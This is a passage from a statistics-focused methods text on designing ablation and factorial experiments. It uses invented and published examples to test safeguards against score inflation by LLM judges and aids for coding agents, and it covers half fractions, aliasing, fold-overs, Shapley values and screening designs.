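The factorial's advantage grows with the number of factors, k. For the same total number of runs, one-at-a-time ablation with equal groups estimates each effect with (k+1)/2 times the factorial's variance. *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design* (Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer, 2003) reports that with seven factors in eight runs, a balanced design has a quarter of the variance of a one-at-a-time design.

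The shared baseline causes another problem. If its measured inflation is 1 point too high by chance, every safeguard added to it looks 1 point better than it is. The team may then conclude that all four safeguards work, when only the baseline result is unusual.

However, this comparison favours the factorial because it concerns main effects. To estimate the effect of masking on a bare pipeline without assuming that any interactions are zero, a team can use only two of the sixteen cells. Each contains N/16 calls, so the variance of the estimate is 32s²/N, more than three times that of the equal-group ablation. The ablation is therefore more precise for a team that cares about only one starting point.

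Neither design can detect a safeguard's effect if the test task doesn't reveal it. *AURA* (2026) reports an ablation of an LLM agent on routine activities, such as sleeping at home at 6 a.m., which pass any reasonable check. The LLM judge's scores had noise of about ±0.03, which hid the contribution of every component. On a harder set of factual questions, the full system scored 0.64 and the plain model 0.07. A team testing safeguards should first check that its pipeline clearly inflates scores on the chosen questions when no safeguards are used.

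### How researchers run ablations now

Reviewers often expect ablations. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) reports that nearly half of the 2023 to 2025 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had at least one review that mentioned them. In a sample of 50 papers whose reviewers had suggested specific ablations, the papers' authors accepted the suggestions as valid in 41 cases.

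The benchmark tests whether language models can plan ablations from a paper's description of its method, or identify ablations missing from a paper. The best system found 45% of the ablations that authors had run or reviewers had requested. The expected plan is a list of separate changes, each removing or modifying a component. In the papers used for the planning task, 59% of ablations modified a component and 41% removed one.

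*AblationBench* also relies on LLM judges, and guards against bias with hidden labels, shuffled order and a majority vote of three models. These resemble the safeguards considered here, and testing every combination of them would take eight cells.

Textbook advice on ablation is more careful than common practice. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) teaches students to remove components one at a time, add them cumulatively, or swap a component for a simpler one, which it considers the most rigorous option when a natural substitute exists. It recommends using the same random seeds and reporting the same confidence intervals as in the main result, and warns that an ablation doesn't prove that components are independent. A separate chapter on operating conditions recommends factorial designs because changing one factor at a time can miss an advantage that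 appears only when two conditions coincide.

AI research agents may now be learning to change only one thing at a time, a strict rule that Fisher objected to in 1926. *NanoResearch* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system that stores lessons from past projects as reusable skills. One stored skill is to change exactly one component per ablation, because combining changes "makes attribution impossible". This is good advice for a researcher who runs only one altered system, but it is wrong for a balanced set of combinations, where the analysis can separate the effects of the changes even though most cells contain several.

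The developers' ablation of the system includes four versions with one part missing and three with only some parts present. They see "clear synergy" because every partial version performs worse than the full system. But the same pattern would appear if the parts' effects simply added up. To show synergy, the developers would also need to test a version with none of the parts and compare the full system's gain with the sum of the parts' separate gains.

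A cumulative ablation is sometimes the natural choice. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, LLM agents revised their answers after reading either a candidate answer as plain text or the views of six named people. Judges who saw none of this material gave lower ratings to answers revised after the named views than to those revised after the plain text. The two conditions differed in repetition, attribution to people and, in half the trials, an authority label such as "team leader". To separate these differences, the researchers added a condition that repeated the text six times without names.

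On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, repetition raised ratings by 0.022 points on a five-point scale, attribution lowered them by 0.149, and the authority label lowered them by a further 0.041. With the label counted at half weight, these effects must sum to the overall difference of −0.148 because each step starts where the previous one ended. This sequence also means that the experiment measured attribution only with repeated text, and its effect could differ for a single statement. The attribution step also changed names, conversational framing and the apparent number of speakers together. A full factorial would have been awkward here because an authority label needs a speaker.

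Selective reporting is another risk. In one task in *Act As a Real Researcher*, an agent must search 150 experiment logs for missing ablations and judge whether the authors left out the unfavourable ones. A full factorial design makes omissions easier to spot, because its factors and levels determine which cells should exist.

### When changing one thing at a time is better

Testing one safeguard at a time is best for debugging. If inflation jumps when a team switches on only rewriting, the team knows to check the rewriter, and may find that it is adding its own name to the answers. In a factorial experiment, the same fault would affect eight cells and could look like a real effect, so it makes sense to test each safeguard alone on a few questions before starting the full experiment.

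One-at-a-time ablation also suits a team with a settled pipeline and one decision to make. If the team runs all four safeguards and wants to know whether it can drop rewriting, it needs two cells, with and without rewriting, and should use all its judge calls on them. Krishnamachari considers one-at-a-time sweeps the right starting point when there are many possible changes and little time. Having fewer cells reduces set-up work, but it reduces judge calls only if the team accepts less precise estimates.

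The strongest evidence for one-at-a-time experiments comes from engineering, where the aim is often to find a good combination rather than to explain it. In an adaptive search, the experimenter changes one factor, keeps the change if the result improves, and otherwise reverses it before trying the next factor. This search finds the best result, an inflation of 1, after testing only five of the sixteen invented cells. The experimenter can try the safeguards in any order because each one helps in every setting.

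The order of testing matters when a safeguard reduces bias alone but increases it when added to another. In the earlier invented example, inflation was 12 with neither safeguard, 9 with masking alone, 8 with rewriting alone and 10 with both. A team that tries masking first keeps it, finds that adding rewriting raises inflation to 10, and stops at 9. A team that tries rewriting first stops at 8, the best result.

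Frey and colleagues tested the method on 66 outcomes from 27 published full factorial experiments. They simulated an adaptive search and a small fractional design with the same number of runs, added random error, and recorded the share of the possible improvement each achieved. They graded interactions by the share of variation between cells that the main effects did not explain, from mild (under 10%) to dominant (over 50%).

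| Interactions | No error: adaptive search | No error: fractional design | Error as large as the effects: adaptive search | Error as large as the effects: fractional design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100% | 99% | 69% | 75% |
| Moderate | 96% | 90% | 64% | 70% |
| Strong | 86% | 67% | 56% | 50% |
| Dominant | 80% | 39% | 59% | 35% |

One of the experiments had four two-level factors, as the safeguard experiment does, and measured the porosity of a sprayed coating. Average porosity was 6.03%, and the best cell had 1.02%. With no experimental error, the fractional design always led to a porosity of 2.13% or 2.17%, because it chose settings from main effects alone. The adaptive search averaged 1.5% and sometimes found the best cell.

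The search can't estimate interactions, yet it copes better with them, probably because it tests each change at the settings it has already chosen, so the result includes any interactions with those settings. Frey and Wang (2006) support this with a mathematical model in *Adaptive One-Factor-at-a-Time Experimentation and Expected Value of Improvement*. They proved that the search exploits two-factor interactions when these are large and main effects when interactions are small. It achieves a large part of the possible improvement as long as experimental error isn't large compared with the main effects.

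These results don't show that adaptive search beats a full factorial, which would always find the best cell if there were no error. They also give little reason to prefer adaptive search for the invented safeguards. Interactions account for only about 4% of the variation between those sixteen cells, because self-exclusion has such a large main effect. The standard error of 1 point per cell assumed earlier is about 0.3 times the spread of the cells. At that level of error, with mild interactions, both simulated methods achieved 96% of the possible improvement. A larger error would favour the fractional design.

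An older, stricter rule of thumb comes from the statistician Cuthbert Daniel, who suggested in 1973 that experimenters should change one factor at a time only when effects are at least four times the standard deviation of the error. Frey and colleagues found no empirical or theoretical test of this rule. If that standard deviation is 1 point, rewriting (4 points) and self-exclusion (8 points) would qualify on a bare pipeline, but masking and instructions would not.

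Liu argues that adding components one by one is unreliable for LLM agents. In Liu's example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this search would stop at tool use alone, which gets 22% of answers correct, and miss the best combination, which gets 43%. But in the published table, tool use plus reflection gets 33%, so the search would have continued. Adding structured reasoning next leads to the 43% combination.

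A successful search produces a good pipeline but leaves open which safeguards reduce bias, because it estimates each safeguard's effect only under the settings in place at that step. The search also has to run in sequence, so if a provider updates a judge model halfway through, the team may attribute the update's effect to a safeguard. A factorial experiment or an ordinary ablation can reduce this risk by running the calls from all cells in random order.

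### Sharing out the total with Shapley values

Some teams want to know each safeguard's share of the total improvement, with the shares adding up to that total. The Shapley value, from game theory, provides this by averaging a safeguard's contribution over every possible order of adding the safeguards. Four safeguards can be added in 24 orders.

The calculation is simpler if the orders are grouped by how many other safeguards are already on. For masking in the sixteen invented cells, the fall in inflation is 3 points with no others on. With one other on, it is 1, 3 or 1 (for R, J and X), an average of 1.67. With two or three others on, it is always 1. Masking's Shapley value is the average of the four stages:

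¼ (3 + 1.67 + 1 + 1) = 1.67

The same method gives 2.17 for rewriting, 1 for instructions and 6.17 for self-exclusion. Apart from rounding, the four values sum to the real fall of 11. The main effects are similar in size, at 1.5, 2, 1 and 6, but sum to 10.5. The two measures differ because a main effect weights all eight settings of the other safeguards equally, while the Shapley value gives a quarter of the weight to the setting with none of the others on and another quarter to the setting with all of them on.

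Liu calculated exact Shapley values for the HotpotQA agent and found 0.177 for tool use, 0.028 for structured reasoning, 0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning. Their sum matches the real gain of 0.163 to within rounding, unlike the totals from either form of ablation.

*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) compared the Shapley values of different models in the planning, reasoning and action modules with an LLM's ratings of the same abilities. On algebra problems, the correlations were 0.81, 0.77 and 0.67. This suggests that the values reflect real differences in ability, although the LLM's ratings may themselves be biased.

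Exact Shapley values require testing every combination of safeguards, so they summarise a full factorial experiment but don't reduce the number of runs it needs. They are useful for dividing credit among safeguards, but a team should not use them to decide which to drop. For example, rewriting's Shapley share of the improvement is 2.17 points, but removing it from the full pipeline reduces the improvement by only 1 point.

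## Running half the combinations and reading aliased effects

A half fraction tests the four safeguards in eight cells instead of sixteen. It estimates every main effect, but it can't separate the interaction between any two safeguards from the interaction between the other two. With the invented numbers, this overlap could lead a team to keep a safeguard that isn't worth its cost.

### Building the half

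The design starts with all eight combinations of masking (M), rewriting (R) and judge instructions (J), with + for on and − for off. Multiplying the three signs in each row gives the setting for self-exclusion (X), so X = MRJ. Statisticians call this rule a generator. Woods and Lewis (2015) build the same design in *Design of Experiments for Screening* by giving the fourth factor the column that would otherwise hold the three-way interaction of the first three.

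| M | R | J | X = MRJ | Safeguards on | Invented inflation, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | − | None | 12 |
| + | − | − | + | M, X | 3 |
| − | + | − | + | R, X | 3 |
| + | + | − | − | M, R | 7 |
| − | − | + | + | J, X | 3 |
| + | − | + | − | M, J | 8 |
| − | + | + | − | R, J | 7 |
| + | + | + | + | All four | 1 |

Every cell has an even number of safeguards on. Each safeguard is on in four cells, and the columns are balanced, as in the full design. Main effects are calculated the same way, except that the divisor is four instead of eight. For masking, this gives (19 − 25) ÷ 4 = −1.5, which matches the full table.

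No two of these cells differ by just one safeguard. If a team uses all four safeguards and wants to know what dropping rewriting would do, it can't look up the result, because the cell with only the other three on is in the missing half. It has to work out the answer from the estimated effects, and aliasing makes that difficult.

### Finding the aliases by multiplication

Any column multiplied by itself gives a plus in every row, which statisticians write as I. Multiplying both sides of X = MRJ by X therefore gives

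I = MRJX

The defining relation means that the four-way interaction's column is plus in all eight rows, so that interaction can't be separated from the overall mean.

Multiplying the defining relation by any other effect and cancelling any letter that appears twice gives that effect's alias. For judge instructions, J × MRJX = MRX, so the J column is identical to the column for the three-way interaction of the other safeguards. For the interaction between rewriting and self-exclusion, RX × MRJX = MJ.

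Two effects with identical columns have the same estimate, which Woods and Lewis show is on average the sum of the two effects. The choice of design determines which effects are added together, but not how large the unwanted one is.

The resolution of a fraction is the number of letters in the shortest term of its defining relation, not counting I.

| Resolution | Example of a defining relation | What is aliased |
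|---|---|---|
| III | I = MRX | Some main effects with two-factor interactions |
| IV | I = MRJX | Main effects only with three-factor or higher interactions, but some two-factor interactions with each other |
| V | I = MRJXZ, where Z is a fifth factor | Main effects and two-factor interactions only with three-factor or higher interactions |

Half of a four-factor design can have resolution IV at best, and a poorly chosen generator gives a lower resolution. With the generator X = MR, the defining relation would be I = MRX, and masking would be aliased with RX. On the invented numbers, the estimate for masking would be −1.5 + 1 = −0.5, and the team might well drop masking.

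Rosenbaum and Zubizarreta (2024), in *Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies*, say the art of choosing a fraction is to alias effects thought important with effects thought negligible. They also note that a resolution IV design can give clear estimates of main effects even when the two-factor interactions can't be separated from one another.

### What the half gets right and wrong

The eight invented cells give seven estimates, which can be checked against the full table.

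| Effects added together | Values in the full table | Estimate from the half |
|---|---|---|
| M + RJX | −1.5 + 0 | −1.5 |
| R + MJX | −2 + 0 | −2 |
| J + MRX | −1 − 0.5 | −1.5 |
| X + MRJ | −6 + 0 | −6 |
| MR + JX | +0.5 + 0 | +0.5 |
| MX + RJ | +0.5 + 0 | +0.5 |
| RX + MJ | +1 + 0 | +1 |

The estimates for masking, rewriting and self-exclusion are correct. The estimate for judge instructions is −1.5 instead of −1 because it includes the three-way interaction of the other safeguards. Judge instructions therefore look as effective as masking, although they remove a third less bias.

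Experimenters usually justify resolution IV by the principle of effect hierarchy, which holds that main effects and two-factor interactions are more likely to matter than higher-order ones. Woods and Lewis report substantial evidence for it from physical experiments. The principle may hold less well for safeguards, because a three-way interaction like MRX could easily arise when one safeguard removes most of the bias that the others act on.

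### Choosing between two aliased interactions

The last estimate in the table, +1, could come from an overlap between rewriting and self-exclusion (RX), an overlap between masking and judge instructions (MJ), or both. The eight results fit these explanations equally well.

One common guide is effect heredity, the idea that factors with large main effects are more likely to interact. JMP's statistical software help page *Effect Heredity* (2021) bases this on the observation that factors with small main effects tend not to have significant interactions. Here, effect heredity favours RX, because self-exclusion (−6) and rewriting (−2) have the two largest main effects. The way the pipeline works also favours RX, since rewriting can't reduce the bias in a self-vote that no longer counts.

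Neither argument is proof. Woods and Lewis warn that heredity can fail, particularly in industrial experiments. The software company Stat-Ease teaches the same shortcut with a nine-factor arc-welding experiment, in which factors A and B have significant main effects and also appear to interact. But Stat-Ease's *How to de-alias a foldover to reveal the true two-factor interactions* (2026) adds that factors can interact even when neither shows a significant main effect. If the real interaction were the aliased one between C and H, the experimenter would wrongly drop both factors from further study.

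The MJ interaction also has a plausible explanation. If judges partly follow instructions to disregard authorship, less bias remains for hiding the names to remove.

Whether the interaction is RX or MJ affects which safeguards the team should run. With self-exclusion on, rewriting removes 2 − 1 = 1 point on average if the interaction is RX, and 2 points if it is MJ. If rewriting is worthwhile only when it removes more than 1.5 points of inflation, as in the earlier example, the team should drop it if the interaction is RX and keep it if it is MJ.

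### A half fraction on a coding agent

Ho and colleagues used this design to test four aids for a coding agent that writes input files for GEOS, a program that simulates underground processes. Retrieval lets the agent search the documentation by meaning. A validator lets it check a draft against the program's formal rules. A completion check applies the same rules when the agent tries to finish, and makes it keep working if the files are invalid. Memory is a short list of GEOS terms that stays in the prompt.

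They ran each of the eight cells three times on 17 tasks. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the agent's files match a reference set.

| Aids on | Mean score | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | 0.024 |
| Retrieval, memory | 0.885 | 0.014 |
| Completion check, memory | 0.919 | 0.004 |
| Retrieval, completion check | 0.857 | 0.045 |
| Validator, memory | 0.921 | 0.007 |
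| Retrieval, validator | 0.893 | 0.033 |
| Completion check, validator | 0.917 | 0.004 |
| All four | 0.885 | 0.008 |

Ho and colleagues report the four main effects from these cells. Retrieval lowered the score by 0.037, while the validator (+0.011), memory (+0.008) and the completion check (−0.008) made little difference. They don't report standard errors or the three sums of aliased interactions, but readers can calculate both from the table.

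The average variance within a cell is about 0.00050, so the standard deviation is 0.022. Each effect compares 12 runs with 12 others, which gives a standard error of 0.022 × √(1/12 + 1/12) = 0.009. Scores vary much more in some cells than in others, but this doesn't change the standard error because every effect weights all eight cells equally.

| Interactions added together | Estimate |
|---|---|
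| Retrieval × completion check, plus validator × memory | −0.010 |
| Retrieval × validator, plus completion check × memory | +0.007 |
| Retrieval × memory, plus completion check × validator | +0.002 |

The harm from retrieval is four standard errors from zero, so it is almost certainly real on these tasks. None of the interaction sums is clearly different from zero, but there could still be interactions. Two aliased interactions could cancel out, and the first sum could plausibly be as large as −0.03, close to the main effect of retrieval.

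Ho and colleagues give the interaction between retrieval and the completion check as an example of one that ablation could miss. Their half fraction can't isolate it either, because the design mixes it with the interaction between the validator and memory. They also acknowledge that the completion check and the validator overlap, since both apply the same rules. The sum that includes the interaction between these two aids is close to zero, probably because neither raised the score much on these tasks, so there was little benefit to share.

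The easier tasks also left little room for improvement, since the agent already scored 0.910 on them without any aids. On ten harder tasks, the score rose from 0.720 with no aids to 0.783 with all but retrieval, but they ran only three of the eight cells on those tasks. They describe the completion check as the dominant aid for GEOS, but the factorial data don't support this. Its main effect on the easier tasks was slightly negative, and on the harder tasks the agent reached 0.768 with only the validator and memory.

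Rosenbaum and Zubizarreta remark that experimenters would rarely repeat a very small half fraction when they could run the full design. The 24 runs in this experiment would have covered all sixteen cells once, with eight runs left over. Repeating cells did measure noise directly, however, and whether running only half of them saves anything depends on how much work each cell takes to set up.

Ho and colleagues also tested versions of the four aids on LAMMPS, a program that simulates molecules, but the six combinations they ran don't follow a generator. Pashley and Bind call a design with this kind of more flexible subset an incomplete factorial. With one of the two models tested, the agent scored 4.56 out of 10 with no aids, and memory had the largest reported effect of the four, +2.13.

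But memory was on in every cell except the one with no aids, so the +2.13 is the average of the other five cells minus the score with no aids, and it includes whatever the other aids contributed. A regression on the same six scores, assuming the effects add up, gives +1.16 for memory and +1.17 for retrieval. A proper half fraction is balanced, which prevents this kind of error.

### Running more cells

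The most complete remedy is to run the other half, the eight cells with an odd number of safeguards on. Its defining relation is I = −MRJX, so each estimate is the difference between two aliased effects instead of their sum. For judge instructions, the first half gives J + MRX = −1.5 and the second gives J − MRX = −0.5. Their average is J = −1, and half their difference is MRX = −0.5. Similarly, RX + MJ = 1 and RX − MJ = 1, so RX is 1 and MJ is zero.

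Splitting the work this way also partly protects the results if a judge model changes between the two halves. If the change raised every score in the second half by the same amount, it would affect only the estimate of the four-way interaction, which few teams would want to interpret.

Some teams may already have run the odd half. Adding each safeguard alone to a bare pipeline covers the four cells with one safeguard on, and removing each alone from the full pipeline covers the four with three on. A team that has run both ablations therefore has a complete resolution IV half fraction, plus the bare and full pipelines, and can calculate balanced main effects without another call.

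A partial fold-over needs only four more cells. The team reruns the four cells that have one chosen safeguard off, this time with it on. The statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, applies this to the same eight-run design and shows that the resulting twelve runs have resolution V, so no two-factor interaction is aliased with another.

Suppose the team folds over on judge instructions. It adds J (11 points), M, R, J (6), M, J, X (2) and R, J, X (2). It now has every combination of masking, rewriting and self-exclusion with instructions on, so it can calculate RX directly from those eight cells:

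RX = (22 − 18) ÷ 4 = +1

The original sum of RX and MJ was also +1, so MJ must be zero. This assumes that RX doesn't depend on judge instructions, which is true in the invented table.

It is safest to fold over on the safeguard least likely to change how the others interact. If the team had folded over on self-exclusion instead, it would have had all eight combinations with self-votes excluded, where masking and rewriting don't overlap. It would have concluded that MR was zero and JX was +0.5, the reverse of the truth. Reversing all four safeguards at once would add no new combinations, because every cell would turn into another cell from the same half.

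The twelve runs are no longer balanced, which reduces precision. NIST gives each regression coefficient a standard error of σ/√8, where σ is the standard deviation of one run. A balanced twelve-run design would give σ/√12. The extra four cells therefore separate the interactions without making any estimate more precise than the original eight did. NIST also notes that its analysis leaves no data for estimating σ, but repeated calls within each cell would provide them.

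Adding a single cell is cheaper but much less reliable. Suppose the team assumes that the two smaller interaction sums are MR and MX, and wants to decide between RX and MJ. The estimated effects give these predictions for two of the missing cells:

| Added cell | Prediction if RX | Prediction if MJ | Value in the full table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting alone | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8 |
| Masking alone | 9.5 | 8.5 | 9 |

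The result for rewriting alone favors RX, but the result for masking alone falls exactly halfway between the two explanations' predictions. The calculation ignores the three-way interaction, which shifts both results by half a point. The predictions also differ by only 1 point, and noise could easily shift a single cell by that much.

Ho and colleagues ran a second half-fraction, once per cell, on 30 tasks for the fluid simulator OpenFOAM. The completion check raised the score by 0.168, and the other aids had effects of 0.007 or less. The largest interaction sum in their data, which they don't report, is −0.017. It could mean that memory lowers the score when the completion check is on, or that retrieval and the validator are less effective when used together.

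They also ran one cell from the other half, with everything on except retrieval. Its predicted score is 0.846 if the interaction involves the completion check and 0.862 if it involves retrieval, and the other two sums could shift either prediction by at most 0.004. The actual score was 0.847, which suggests that the interaction involves the completion check, as heredity would suggest. The evidence is weak, though, because rerunning the cell with retrieval and the completion check on changed its score from 0.887 to 0.870, a difference as large as the gap between the two predictions.

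### Separating aliases without new runs

Wu (2017), in *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions*, argues that describing aliased effects differently can sometimes separate them without further runs, which statisticians had long assumed were necessary. The method uses conditional main effects, each of which is the effect of one factor at a fixed setting of another.

Suppose rewriting has a main effect of −2 and the sum MR + JX is also −2. If the interaction is MR, rewriting removes 4 points when masking is on and nothing when it is off, so a single conditional effect explains both numbers. If the interaction is JX, rewriting always removes 2 points, and an unrelated interaction happens to be the same size. An analyst using Wu's method prefers the first explanation because it is simpler.

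The method works because conditional effects have distinct columns, even though the masking-by-rewriting (MR) and instructions-by-self-exclusion (JX) columns are identical in all eight cells. The column for rewriting given masking is zero wherever masking is off, and the column for instructions given self-exclusion is zero wherever self-exclusion is off. These two columns are correlated, but one can still fit the data better than the other.

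Wu, in *cmenet*, gives the main selection rule. When a main effect and one of its interactions are similar in size, the analyst replaces both with the factor's effect at a single setting of the other factor. That setting is "on" if the two effects have the same sign and "off" if their signs differ. In an injection-moulding experiment, the main effect of pressure and its interaction with screw speed were replaced with an effect of pressure on shrinkage only at high screw speed. The simpler model explained 96.1% of the variation, compared with 96.2% for the original.

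The rule would mislead the team on the earlier invented numbers. The sum RX + MJ is +1, and the main effects closest to it in size are those of masking and judge instructions, both −1.5. If the team counted these as similar, it would conclude that masking works mainly when instructions are off, or that instructions work mainly when masking is off, and couldn't tell which. In the full table, neither changes the other's effect. The +1 comes from rewriting and self-exclusion, because rewriting removes 3 points without self-exclusion and 1 with it. Since rewriting has an effect in both settings, this interaction is only half the size of its main effect. The rule suits safeguards that work in one setting and do nothing in the other.

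Simplicity can also conflict with heredity. Wu reanalyses a filtration experiment that tested four factors in eight runs, with the defining relation I = ABCD. The significant effects were A, C, D, AD and DB. The method combined D and DB into one conditional effect, meaning that stirring rate matters only at a low concentration of formaldehyde. But DB is aliased with AC, and A and C had significant main effects while B did not, so AC would have been the choice under heredity.

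Sometimes two conditional models fit equally well. Peng (2018), in *Discussion*, applies the method to an experiment on how quickly people's eyes focus, with seven factors in eight runs. In one model, illumination matters only at one of two viewing distances, and in another, sharpness of vision matters only at that distance. Both explain 99.05% of the variation because illumination and sharpness always changed together at that distance. That design had resolution III, but a tie can also occur at resolution IV if two safeguards have main effects of the same size as the interaction sum.

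Su and Wu, who developed the method into a set of rules, say only that it can "sometimes" separate aliased effects. A design can also support only a limited number of conditional effects. *An Evaluation of Estimation Capacity Under the Conditional Main Effect Parameterization* (2019) derives the exact condition for estimating a chosen set of them together with all the main effects.

The method is probably most useful for deciding which missing cell to run next. If rewriting works only when masking is on, rewriting alone should leave inflation the same as in the bare pipeline. The rewriting-only cell is in the half that wasn't run, and running it with enough calls to keep the noise small would test the explanation directly.

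## Screening a longer list of pipeline choices

Besides the four safeguards, a judging pipeline involves many other choices, such as how to order the answers, whether to strip their formatting, and whether the judge should reason before giving a verdict. Any of these could change score inflation, but a full factorial experiment on eleven two-level choices would need 2,048 cells. A screening experiment tests all eleven in one or two dozen cells to find the few that deserve closer study.

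| Factor | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Masking (M), rewriting (R), judge instructions (J), self-exclusion (X) | As before | As before |
| Answer order (O) | One random order | Two opposite orders, averaged |
| Length adjustment (L) | Raw win rates | Win rates corrected for answer length |
| Formatting (F) | Headings and lists kept | Plain text |
| Reasoning first (T) | Verdict only | Reasoning, then verdict |
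| Rating scale | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
| Temperature (randomness in the judge's replies) | 0 | 1 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | None | Two |

Screening varies choices that an experiment on the safeguards alone would keep fixed, so the team has to make sure that inflation means the same thing in every cell. For example, if the rating scale is one of those choices, the team should convert ratings on both scales to win rates before calculating inflation.

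Screening makes sense when the list is long, nobody knows which choices matter, and each cell takes work to set up. Adding factors to a balanced design does not reduce precision, so the variance of a main effect is still 4s²/N with eleven factors.

The team should keep borderline factors at this stage. Woods and Lewis note that experimenters often care more about finding every factor that matters than about avoiding false alarms, because a factor they miss gets no further study. A false alarm only makes the next experiment larger than necessary.

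### Eight factors in 16 cells

The first eight factors fit in 16 cells. The design starts with all sixteen combinations of M, R, J and X, and gives each of the other four factors the column of a three-way interaction:

O = MRJ, L = MRX, F = MJX, T = RJX

This design has resolution IV, so no main effect shares a column with a two-factor interaction. But the 28 two-factor interactions share only seven columns, with four in each. The estimates below come from the invented sixteen-cell table, assuming the four added choices have no effect at all.

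| Interactions added together | Estimate |
|---|---|
| MR + JO + XL + FT | +0.5 |
| MJ + RO + XF + LT | 0 |
| MX + RL + JF + OT | +0.5 |
| RJ + MO + XT + LF | 0 |
| RX + ML + JT + OF | +1 |
| JX + MF + RT + OL | 0 |
| MT + RF + JL + XO | 0 |

The six interactions among the safeguards fall in six different groups, which helps if the team expects these interactions to be the large ones. The team can't confirm that expectation from the data, because the +1 could equally come from the interaction between masking and length adjustment, between instructions and reasoning, or between answer order and formatting.

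The estimated main effects of the four safeguards are exactly right. But length adjustment shares its column with the three-way interaction MRX, so it appears to lower inflation by 0.5 points when it has no effect. A team with seven factors could avoid this by assigning none of them to the MRX column.

### Eleven factors in 12 cells

In 1946 Plackett and Burman published designs that test up to N − 1 factors in N runs, where N is a multiple of four. Chang and Li (2026), in *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications*, print the 12-run version, which is easy to build. It starts with one row of signs:

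+ + − + + + − − − + −

Moving the last sign to the front gives the second row, and repeating this gives eleven rows. The twelfth row is all minus.

Each main effect can be estimated independently of the other main effects, but not of the two-factor interactions. Eleven factors have 55 of these interactions, and the 45 that don't involve a given factor each contribute to the estimate of its main effect with a weight of plus or minus one third.

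The table shows both designs applied to the invented numbers. The eleven factors occupy the columns in the order listed earlier, and the seven added choices again have no real effect.

| Main effect, points | True value | 16 cells, eight factors | 12 cells, eleven factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.83 |
| Rewriting | −2 | −2 | −2.17 |
| Judge instructions | −1 | −1 | −1.17 |
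| Self-exclusion | −6 | −6 | −6.17 |
| Length adjustment | 0 | −0.5 | −0.17 |
| Formatting | 0 | 0 | −0.83 |
| Worked examples | 0 | Not tested | −0.83 |

The 12 cells rank the safeguards correctly but make formatting and worked examples look almost as useful as judge instructions. The MR, MX and RX interactions total 2 points, and a third of that total accounts for 0.67 points of the distortion. The three-way interaction accounts for the other 0.17.

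Eleven factors can also be screened with a 16-cell fraction of resolution III. Woods and Lewis point out that each interaction then biases at most one main effect, but by its full size, while in the 12-run design it biases nine main effects by a third of its size. The 12-run design has the advantage that no interaction's column is identical to a main effect's, so an analyst can sometimes work out which interaction is responsible for the bias.

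A safer option is to also run the mirror image of each of the 12 cells, with every factor switched to its other setting. This reverses the sign of each main effect but not of a two-factor interaction, because the two reversals cancel. The interactions therefore drop out of the differences between mirrored cells. With all 24 cells, the false effects of formatting and worked examples shrink from 0.83 points to 0.17.

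A team could also use 24 cells to run both forms of one-at-a-time ablation for the eleven factors. Woods and Lewis show that combining the two forms, like the mirrored design, keeps two-factor interactions from biasing the main-effect estimates. But each estimate uses only four of the 24 results, so its variance is six times as large as in the mirrored design.

### Rewriting at three strengths

A two-level experiment can miss a factor that works best at a middle setting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inflation is 12 points with no rewriting, 9 when the rewriter replaces a tenth of the words, and 12 again when it replaces half. Comparing only the two extremes would show no effect. Mahbub and Feng's opposite results for light and heavy rewriting suggest this could happen.

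Definitive screening designs address this problem. *A Class of Three-Level Designs for Definitive Screening* (Jones and Nachtsheim, 2011) describes how to test m factors at three levels in 2m + 1 runs, which means 17 runs for eight factors and 23 for eleven. All but one of the runs come in pairs. In each pair, one factor stays at its middle level, while every other factor is at one extreme in the first run and the opposite extreme in the second. The remaining run sets every factor to its middle level.

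As before, mirroring keeps main effects from being aliased with two-factor interactions, and here it also keeps them from being aliased with curvature. No two-factor interaction is completely aliased with another, although many are correlated. Standard errors for main effects are only roughly 5% to 15% larger than in comparable two-level designs.

The designs are much worse at detecting curvature than main effects. With six factors, they have an 82% chance of detecting a main effect that moves the result by two standard deviations of a single run from the lowest setting to the highest, but only a 24% chance of detecting that the middle setting differs from both extremes by one standard deviation. Doubling the number of factors to 12 raises the chance of detecting this curvature to only 32%, because each factor is at its middle level in just three runs, however large the design is. A team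 that mainly wants to know the best strength of rewriting should test that separately.

A bigger obstacle is that all the factors must be quantities. Temperature and the share of words replaced have midpoints, but a judge either sees a name or doesn't. Jones and Nachtsheim's follow-up paper offers two ways to add yes-or-no factors. One keeps interactions and curvature from biasing the estimates of main effects. The other makes those estimates independent of one another, but interactions involving the yes-or-no factors can bias them.

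In a conference talk, Jones introduced a newer family of designs that mix two-level and three-level factors. The 16-run version takes up to four numerical factors at three levels and eight factors at two levels. It would fit all eleven choices here, with rewriting strength, temperature and the number of worked examples at three levels and the other eight at two.

### What screening takes for granted

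Small designs depend on the assumption of effect sparsity, which is that few factors matter and most effects are negligible. Screening also relies on the principles of hierarchy and heredity that helped to interpret the half fraction. Screening on main effects alone requires strong heredity, meaning that both factors in an important interaction have large main effects.

These are patterns in past experiments, and they don't always hold. *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application* (Li, 2006) set out to quantify them using 113 data sets from published factorial experiments in engineering. Sparsity, for example, didn't hold in a 12-run biosensor experiment that Chang and Li describe, where seven of the ten factors were significant.

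Li also found that when experimenters use main effects to raise a result, interactions usually raise it further, but when they use main effects to lower a result, interactions generally counteract the reduction. Safeguards are meant to lower inflation, so this suggests that their effects usually overlap.

Part of the reason may be that many effects are proportional. In the first invented example, masking alone cuts inflation by a quarter (12 to 9 points) and rewriting alone cuts it by a third (12 to 8). Adding these reductions predicts that both together would leave 5 points, but the actual figure is 7. If each safeguard removed the same proportion in combination, 12 × ¾ × ⅔ = 6 points would remain. Proportional effects would therefore explain half the gap, and something else, such as shared clues to authorship, would have to explain the rest.

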